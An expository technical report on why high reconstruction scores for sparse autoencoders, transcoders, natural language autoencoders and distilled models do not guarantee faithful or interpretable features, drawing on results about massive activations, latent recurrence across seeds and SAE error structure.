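# When accurate reconstruction does not bring understanding: sparse autoencoders, transcoders, natural language autoencoders and distillation

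## What a reconstruction score measures and what it leaves open

A reconstruction score measures how closely one system reproduces the numbers that another system holds or computes. Such scores play a large part in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers build a second system whose parts they hope people can read, train it to imitate some piece of a network, and then study the imitation. Engineers do something similar when they compress a large network into a small one. Each method produces an intermediate between the original and its reproduction, which may be a list of active units, a paragraph of English, or the inner states of the smaller network. Interpretability researchers read this intermediate, but the score compares only the original and the reproduction.

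### Activations, layers and features

Most of the originals are transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the vector passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. An activation is the network's vector at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

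Reading those numbers one by one is not much use. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The axes have no special standing, so researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property that the network represents or computes with (that the text is in French, say), and the usual picture of it is a direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the common assumption behind this picture, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, with only a few of them active at a time. An activation x is then a sum of feature directions f, each multiplied by a strength a:

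x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where nearly all the strengths are zero.

### Four kinds of reproduction

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input through an internal code. If the code were as large as the input, the network could just copy it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that designers therefore restrict the code, traditionally by making it smaller than the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a code much larger than the activation it takes as input, but only a few entries can be nonzero. The encoder computes the entries, and the decoder multiplies each one by its own learned direction and adds up the results. One entry together with its direction is called a latent. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature, but researchers hope that training for both accuracy and sparsity will make latents match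 features. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation, with an L0 between 80 and 320.

A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it models a computation and not only a state. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes it as a wider, sparsely active approximation of the layer. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones. Replacing the network's MLP layers with these transcoders produces a replacement model, which researchers then study in place of the original. Ameisen and colleagues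 call the transcoder's units "features", but this report calls them "latents" to avoid assuming that the original network has anything that matches them.

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair two language models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor that has to reproduce the activation from that text alone.

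Distillation trains a student network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Its purpose is to produce a network that takes less compute to run, not to explain the teacher. The intermediate is the student's internal states or, when the student learns from text the teacher wrote, that text.

### How the scores work

For the systems that reproduce vectors, the basic quantity is the mean squared error. Subtract the reproduction from the original, square each entry of the difference, add up the squares, and average over many inputs. The result depends on how large the activations are to begin with, so researchers usually compare it with the error of a system that ignores its input and always answers with the mean activation. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

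FVE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always guessing the mean)

An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than using the mean, and a negative score means it is worse. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one minus the FVE.

Suppose a network produces only four activations, equally often, each with two numbers: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and using it as the guess for every activation gives a squared error of 10² + 1² = 101. A reproduction that gets the first number right and always puts 0 for the second has a squared error of 1, so its FVE is 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99, and its FVU is about 0.01. If the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second number, the reproduction has lost all the information that determines the answer.

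Distillation compares the probabilities that a teacher and a student language model assign to every possible next token at each position. A standard measure of the gap between the teacher's distribution P and the student's distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens of P × log(P/Q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With two possible tokens, a teacher at 0.7 and 0.3 and a student at 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02 (using natural logarithms). The formula uses only these output probabilities, so it does not measure how either network computed them.

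### Why zero error does not settle the code

Write E for the encoder, which turns an original x into an intermediate, and D for the decoder, which turns the intermediate into the reproduction D(E(x)). Let g be any invertible map, that is, any re-coding that a second map g⁻¹ undoes exactly. Build a new encoder that applies E and then g, and a new decoder that applies g⁻¹ and then D. The new reproduction is

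D(g⁻¹(g(E(x)))) = D(E(x)).

The re-coding g and its inverse cancel, so the reproduction is identical on every input, and so is any score computed from it, even though the intermediate can be entirely different. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and concludes that accurate reconstruction cannot in general identify the variables behind the data. The same cancellation works for a transcoder, whose target is the layer's output, and for a student network, where g can sit between any two layers.

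Suppose activations depend on temperature t and pressure p, each measured as a distance from its average in comparable units. One code stores t and p separately. Another rotates the pair by 45 degrees and stores two mixtures, u = (t + p)/√2 and v = (p − t)/√2. Its decoder recovers t as (u − v)/√2 and p as (u + v)/√2, so both codes have zero reconstruction error.

| Day | t | p | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
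| Hot, pressure a little high | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| A little warm, pressure high | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Hot, pressure average | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | −2.12 |
| Hot, pressure high | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |

The first two days have the same u, although one is hot and the other has high pressure. Someone labelling u from the days on which it is largest would find hot days with high pressure, and might call it "fine weather". The label would fit those days well, but the original may never use the quantity it names.

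Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use the same 45-degree rotation to distinguish whether information is in the code from whether it is concentrated in a single entry. A linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the code's entries) loses no accuracy under rotation if it can use all the entries, because its weights can be rotated to match. A probe restricted to a single entry can lose a great deal of accuracy.

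Gupte and colleagues also found this pattern in practice. They trained the small language model Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text that the previous one had written, and compared it with a copy that received the same amount of training on real text. An SAE from before this training reconstructed the later generations worse and worse. Further training of the SAE largely repaired the reconstruction. Probes that used all the latents recovered too, but probes that used only the best one, two or five did not. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the results varied with the layer and the measure. Gupte and colleagues do not claim that the extra training rotated anything, but their argument shows that it could have done so without affecting the reconstruction error.

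Checking a code's overall statistics as well as its reconstruction error does not, in general, reveal whether the code is scrambled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the models and the data, infinitely many invertible maps mix every coordinate of a code with every other and still leave the code's distribution unchanged.

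*Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (Hayashi, 2026) gives an example with variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders output a distribution over codes. The example uses a square divided into three rows and three columns. A pipeline writes each point down by its row number and reads it back by its column number. In one VAE, the data fall on the three diagonal cells, so the written and read numbers always agree. In the other, the data fall on three cells off the diagonal, one in each row and one in each column, so the numbers never agree. Both VAEs reconstruct every input perfectly and match on every item of a standard training report, including how often each number occurs. A table counting how often each written number occurs with each read number would show the difference, but the standard report doesn't include one.

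### What restrictions on the code add

The argument from invertible maps works only if the re-coded encoder and decoder are still allowed. Restricting the code rules out many such pairs, which is the main reason to hope that an SAE or an NLA will find something real. But each restriction also favours some codes over others, for reasons that may be unrelated to the original.

A small code tends to keep whatever varies most. Gupte and colleagues derive the exact result for linear autoencoders, where the best code with k numbers captures the k perpendicular directions of greatest variance. In the example with the four activations, a code with a single number would keep the tens and drop the ones. Within the space the code captures, all rotations still reconstruct equally well.

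A sparsity penalty does distinguish between rotations. On a day when only the temperature is unusual, the separate code has one nonzero entry and the rotated code has two, so the penalty favours keeping temperature and pressure apart. But if heat and high pressure nearly always occur together, as in the last row of the table, the rotated code is sparser and the penalty favours "fine weather". The result depends on which properties tend to occur together in the data, even though the network may well use them separately.

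*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE with enough latents can recover the true features in the limit where they become so rare that almost no activation contains two of them, provided that no two feature directions point partly the same way. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, no other solution is as good, apart from reorderings of the latents. SAEs on language models seem to be far from this limit, since they have 80 or 300 latents active at once.

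*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a fixed set of directions may not determine a unique code. For some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every latent has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The paper also gives conditions that come close to ruling this out, mainly that the latents active on actual data must have nearly perpendicular directions. Its standard is agreement between independent training runs, which is weaker than truth because two runs can agree and both be wrong.

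Transcoders have a different form of the same problem. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports that, in a toy model, common sparsity penalties can reward rewriting a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones.

The score does not enforce the usual meanings of English words, although those meanings make a text format look much more restrictive. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back when reading. The reconstruction error would stay the same, but every sentence about dogs would be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in their objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They start both models from ordinary summaries of the input and penalise drift from that starting point, so the text also keeps some of the summaries'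 style.

Information from outside the reconstruction can rule out more re-codings. Ahuja and colleagues show that if the data arise from the hidden variables through a polynomial and the decoder must also be a polynomial, the possible re-codings shrink from all invertible maps to linear ones with a shift, which still include rotations. Then they add data from an intervention that holds one hidden variable fixed, and require one entry of the code to stay constant on those data. In the weather example, if the temperature is held at 3 while the pressure varies, t stays constant but u and v both change. Under their assumptions, the constant entry has to be the fixed variable, up to scale and shift.

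### Three kinds of failure

A good score can go with a bad intermediate in three different ways, and one system can show more than one of them.

A reconstruction can have a high score and still lose part of the original. In the example of the four activations, the FVE was 0.99, but the reconstruction lost the sign of the second number, which was the only thing the answer depended on. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". A researcher can't find this missing part in the active latents, however carefully they read them.

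The intermediate may be readable but false, or it may describe a different process from the one in the original. This failure is the hardest to notice from the intermediate alone, because a false account can be as easy to read as a true one. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports on an NLA whose training began from deliberately false descriptions. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, although about 99 per cent of its claims failed a plausibility check. For transcoders the concern is mechanistic faithfulness, which means reaching the same outputs by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original network, and they test for this by perturbing the original.

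The intermediate may also be unreadable to people. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the verbalizer as a plain copy of the model under study, training was unstable and the text came out as nonsense. Text that only the reconstructor could decode would satisfy the objective as well as clear English. Distilled networks are normally unreadable, because even a student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would still be a neural network full of unlabelled activations.

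## How much a high variance-explained score can leave out

The middle layers of many language models resemble the example of the four activations, where one large number almost entirely determined the score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten models and found that a single direction held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest.

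### Massive activations

Massive activations are values far larger than the others around them. They appear in only a few entries of the activation vector and at only a few token positions, often the first in a text. Early MLP layers produce them, and they depend little on the text's content. They cause later layers to attend heavily to the tokens that carry them, called attention sinks.

A few very large values can dominate the variance, because variance squares every distance from the mean. Suppose one entry is 1,000 for one token in 50 and 0 for all the others. The variance of that entry is 0.02 × 0.98 × 1,000², or 19,600. If the variances of all the other entries add up to 200, this entry accounts for 99 per cent of the total.

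The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which data vary most. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance at different points in the small model Pythia-160M. It was 5 per cent in the vectors that enter the network, 93 per cent after the fourth block and 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model with random weights, it was about 5 per cent at most, so the dominant direction comes from training.

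The network also depends on PC1. Removing it from Qwen-2.5-7B raised the next-token loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token) from 2.6 to 8.4. But PC1 holds little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight models to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy was 79 to 87 per cent with or without PC1, and 38 to 40 per cent with PC1 alone. They call the variance outside PC1 the content variance, and it contains most of what interpretability researchers hope to read.

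### Splitting the score

The reconstruction error is a vector, and it splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance of the activations splits in the same way. Let V₁ be the variance along PC1 and V₂ the content variance, and let E₁ and E₂ be the mean squared errors in the same two parts. Then

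FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂).

Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance, V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). By definition E₁ is V₁ × FVU_PC1 and E₂ is V₂ × FVU_content, so

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content.

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained rebuilt PC1 almost exactly, and the error along it was less than 0.3 per cent of the total error. The first term therefore nearly vanishes, which leaves

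FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the content makes up 0.00112 of the variance. The total FVU was 0.00037, which would normally be reported as 99.96 per cent of variance explained. Relative to the content variance, however, the SAEs left 0.00037/0.00112 = 0.33, or a third, unexplained. That fraction is about 890 times the total FVU. The table gives the measured values for this model and five others, all with 64 active latents per token.

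| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained, as usually reported | Content variance unexplained | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

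The Qwen SAEs rank first of the six by the usual score but last on the content, while the Gemma-2-9B SAEs move from last to third. Differences in the usual score between models mostly reflect how dominant PC1 is in each.

The SAEs had still learned a good deal. Delisle and Tan compared them with a simpler method that describes each activation by its 64 largest principal-component coefficients outside PC1. In Qwen, the simpler method left 47 per cent of the content variance unexplained, while the SAE left 32 per cent on the same data. In GPT-2, the simpler method left 36 per cent unexplained and the SAE left 14 per cent.

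Published SAEs often avoid the problem through preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale each token's activation to a standard size. Their content FVU is 1.03 times their total FVU on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times on the original ones. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the median ratio is 98.8 over all tokens, but about 1.03 when the roughly 0.8 per cent of activations with extreme lengths are excluded. The same SAE can therefore have very different scores depending on which tokens the evaluation includes and how it scales their activations.

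### Why each run rebuilds PC1 from different latents

Most of these experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. This limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate.

Suppose the signal to rebuild is 100 units long and points along PC1. One latent that points along PC1 can rebuild it alone at a strength of 100. Two latents that each point 60 degrees away from PC1, on opposite sides, can also rebuild it if each has a strength of 100. Each then contributes 50 along PC1 and about 87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. The sideways parts can point in any direction perpendicular to PC1, and other angles work too, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. Delisle and Tan prove that two SAEs can both rebuild such a signal perfectly even though no latent used in one points in nearly the same direction as any latent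 used in the other. A sparsity limit of 64 active latents allows the two-latent solutions as well as the one-latent solution.

The solution an SAE reaches depends on its random seed, which sets its starting weights. Delisle and Tan call the latents that jointly rebuild PC1 "tiles". Each of their SAEs had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of the latents in use. They trained several SAEs on each model with different seeds and counted a latent as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Latents nearly perpendicular to PC1 recurred at the normal rate for the whole dictionary. Tiles, which are partly aligned with PC1, recurred at most 2.6 per cent of the time. The SAEs for five of the ten models also had one or two latents that pointed mostly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

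### The most important latents recur least

To rank latents by importance, researchers commonly set each one to zero in turn in the reconstruction, run the language model on the result, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. They use these rankings to choose which latents to study when tracing a computation through the network. One would expect the highest-ranked latents to recur most reliably, since the model and its data should constrain them most.

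In GPT-2, by contrast, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results.

The tiles explain the reversal. If one of the two tilted latents in the example is set to zero, the reconstruction has 50 units along PC1 and 87 units sideways, in a direction where the original activation had none. Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents, one latent at a time, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this caused between 88 and 100 per cent of the damage caused by deleting the whole latent. Much of the ranking therefore reflected how much the SAE's own construction relied on a latent, rather than how much the language model relies on some property of the text.

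The mistake has practical consequences. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they first excluded latents even slightly aligned with PC1, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases, respectively.

The reversal appears only at the top of the ranking. Across all latents, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation. The reversal also depends on how the test is done. In GPT-2, leaving the first token of each text out of the loss raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 5.5 to 70 per cent, with no retraining. Replacing a latent's positive values with other positive values from its own range, instead of with zero, raised it to 83 per cent in GPT-2 but only to 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

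The two Gemma models did not show the reversal. In Gemma-2-2B, 87 per cent of the top 50 recurred, and in Gemma-2-9B, 92 per cent did, well above the 58 per cent for their dictionaries as a whole. PC1 is less dominant in these models, and in the test with "is" and "are", editing five latents in Gemma-2-2B worked about 65 per cent of the time under either ranking. Depth within a network also matters. At the last block of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11 per cent of the variance, 96 per cent of the top 50 recurred.

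### Two remedies

One remedy is to penalise the total strength of the active latents. The two tilted latents in the example need a combined strength of 200, while an aligned latent needs only 100, so the penalty favours alignment. In GPT-2, the strongest penalty that Delisle and Tan tried in their main comparison raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of active latents hardly changed, and the unexplained share of the content stayed at 13.9 per cent. The penalty did not reduce PC1 to a single latent. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, but 72 per cent of them now recurred.

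Some older SAEs have a built-in penalty of this kind, called an L1 penalty. Delisle and Tan trained such SAEs on eight models, and in every one at least 95 per cent of the top 50 recurred.

In the other remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 part from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the PC1 part back to its output. In the affected models, the recurrence of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Reconstruction also improved, because a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 at the tokens with massive activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained content fell from 33.0 to 21.8 per cent, and replacing the original activations with their reconstructions increased next-token loss by 44 per cent less than before.

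Removing PC1 helped Qwen far more than any other model. In the other eight models with full measurements, the content error fell by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent of its former value, least in Gemma-2-9B. Between 11 and 28 per cent of the content remained unexplained after the removal. Removing PC1 also did little to improve the ordinary latents, since the recurrence rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

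### Recurrence across the whole dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025) had already reported a low overall rate in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to match each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of latents were shared for Pythia-160M and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents.

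Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unshared latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still appeared in no other. Wider SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK ones. The unshared latents were often interpretable. A language model described one as marking abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well where the latent was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

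Part of the disagreement between SAEs comes from stopping training too early, since the reconstruction score tends to level off long before the latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2 per cent of its latents had a close match in that SAE. At 50 million tokens the share was 29 per cent. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the same pattern in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

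Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million activations per model, which they reused many times, so their rates for whole dictionaries might well rise with more data. This doubt applies less to their result about the top 50, because removing PC1 changed it greatly while the amount of data stayed the same.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what the non-recurring latents have in common. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent, the chance that another run would contain a similar one. Most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average chance was about 75 per cent. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Although they did not recur individually, together they spanned much the same subspace (the set of all their weighted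 sums) in each run. The temperature and pressure codes showed the same pattern, since both pairs of directions spanned the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents contribute most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing random groups of unstable latents did much less harm to both than removing random groups of stable ones, even though the unstable groups were four times as large to make up for their latents being active less often. This is compatible with the finding that the most important latents recur least. The tiles are a small minority, so a random group contains few of them, and removing several tiles together disturbs the cancellation less than removing each alone. Delisle and Tan's figures fit this explanation. In GPT-2, removing the top 50 latents one at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 4.8, whereas removing 455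 PC1-aligned latents together raised it by 2.4.

All these counts compare latents by direction, which is an imperfect guide to what they do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched latents by their effects in two vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a set of vectors. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the width of the SAE. None passed with shuffled matches, so the matching does find real counterparts. But two latents that point the same way can be active on different parts of an image, and removing them then has different effects.

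### Dark matter: the structure of the missing part

Even reproducible latents would describe only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs. In 2024, Engels and colleagues studied what makes up the rest, which they call dark matter. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only activations after the 200th token of each text, so massive activations at the start of a text should have little effect on their results.

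They predicted the SAE's error, x − SAE(x), from its input activation x. They fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations to make Bx as close as possible to the error, then tested it on 97,000 others. The predicted part, Bx, is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

The error is split this way because features the SAE has not learned should appear mostly in the linear part. Suppose an SAE has no latent for French. On French text, its error will include the French direction multiplied by how strongly the activation represents French. A weighted sum of the activation's entries can estimate that strength, so a matrix can predict this part of the error. Mistakes the SAE introduces, or structure in the activations that does not consist of single directions, would be harder to predict this way.

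The errors were surprisingly predictable. The matrix explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. Wider and narrower SAEs also made their largest errors on the same tokens.

As SAEs with the same L0 became wider, their total error shrank, but in the middle layers nearly all of the reduction came from the linear part of the error. The nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the activation's variance across a large range of widths. If this trend continues beyond the widths tested, making SAEs wider will never remove the nonlinear part. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, however, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width.

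They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and automated descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so they only modestly support the idea that the nonlinear part contains few ordinary features.

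Both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the error affect the language model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions, which raises the next-token loss, and then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. Improving the encoder with a slower procedure for choosing which latents to activate cut the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

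Later work fits the idea that the linearly predictable part of an SAE's error consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only, so that they could devote all their latents to one subject. On such text, they had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and a smaller share of the remaining error was linearly predictable. Narrowing the subject therefore mainly removed the error that more latents would be expected to remove.

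### Whether SAE errors do unusual damage

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than the random points did. He called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to lie in the directions that most affect the model's predictions. If so, even an accurate measure of the error's size would understate its effect.

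Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but argued that the comparison was unfair. A random point is equally likely to lie in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Random errors therefore fall largely in directions that the model seldom uses and is less sensitive to. Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier *Interim research report* had tried to improve the baseline by moving each activation towards another one. That also subtracts part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself, and a note added to the report in September 2024 expresses less confidence in its results.

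Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of random artificial activations whose entries vary together as those of real activations do. They took the difference between the two and scaled it to the size of the SAE's error. Against this baseline, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors and baseline errors changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount, although the agreement varied a lot between layers. SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as ordinary differences of the same size between activations. This agrees with the proportional effect on loss that Engels and colleagues found. But a network also uses such differences to tell inputs apart, so an error of this kind can still remove something the model needs.

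*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* traces how Gemma-2-2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them, treating the SAE errors as extra components alongside the latents. Removing the error components completely destroyed the model's performance on the task. The errors may contain information that the computation depends on, or reconstructions without them may be so unlike normal activations that later layers cannot process them properly. In either case, the latents alone do not account for the behaviour. According to the paper, newer methods such as cross-layer transcoders have brought no progress in understanding the error term.

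## Sparse autoencoders tested against known features and random baselines

An SAE may also use the wrong directions for the part of the activation it does reconstruct. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers cannot check the latents directly. They can instead make artificial activations from features they chose and see whether an SAE finds those features. They can also replace part of the SAE, or the network under study, with random numbers and see whether the scores fall.

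### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of, on average, 20 of these directions, each multiplied by a random number near 1. In one dataset, every feature appeared in 0.625 per cent of activations. In the other, the rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 per cent, because the latents of SAEs trained on language models also vary widely in how often they are active.

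Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data. For every true feature, Korznikov and colleagues found the latent with the most similar direction and recorded the cosine similarity. They tested four architectures. TopK allows exactly 20 active latents for each activation, while BatchTopK allows an average of 20 over a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the activation by itself.

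When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

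Wrong directions can score this well because there are 3,200 of them in a space of only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of around 0.1, but the best match for a given activation among 3,200 random directions has about 0.35. Using that direction removes 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of the activation's squared length. A procedure that repeatedly picks the best direction for whatever remains could remove most of the squared length in 20 steps without using any true features.

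The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones because the features were active at unequal rates. A feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. With the rates that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the rarer half for less than 1 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half with almost no loss in its score, so training does little to make it assign latents to those features.

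TopK's success shows that the equal-rate data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other SAEs missed solutions that existed. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. But they had also given the SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. With unequal rates, TopK found about five times as many features as the others, even though their explained variance was the same.

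### Whether the artificial data were too hard

Real activations may be easier to decompose than these artificial ones. A rough estimate comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number of dimensions needed to recover d features with k active at a time grows as a constant times k × log(d/k). Leaving out the constant, the artificial data would need 20 × log(3,200/20), or about 102 dimensions, slightly more than the 100 available. If Gemma-2-2B had as many features as there were latents in each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on it, and 160 were active at once, the figure would be about 980, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. The growth rate doesn't determine the constant, and the true number of features is unknown. Still, the comparison casts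 doubt on the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that a more realistic test would only be harder.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature (such as a breed of dog) can be active only when a general one (dog) is. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs on language models.

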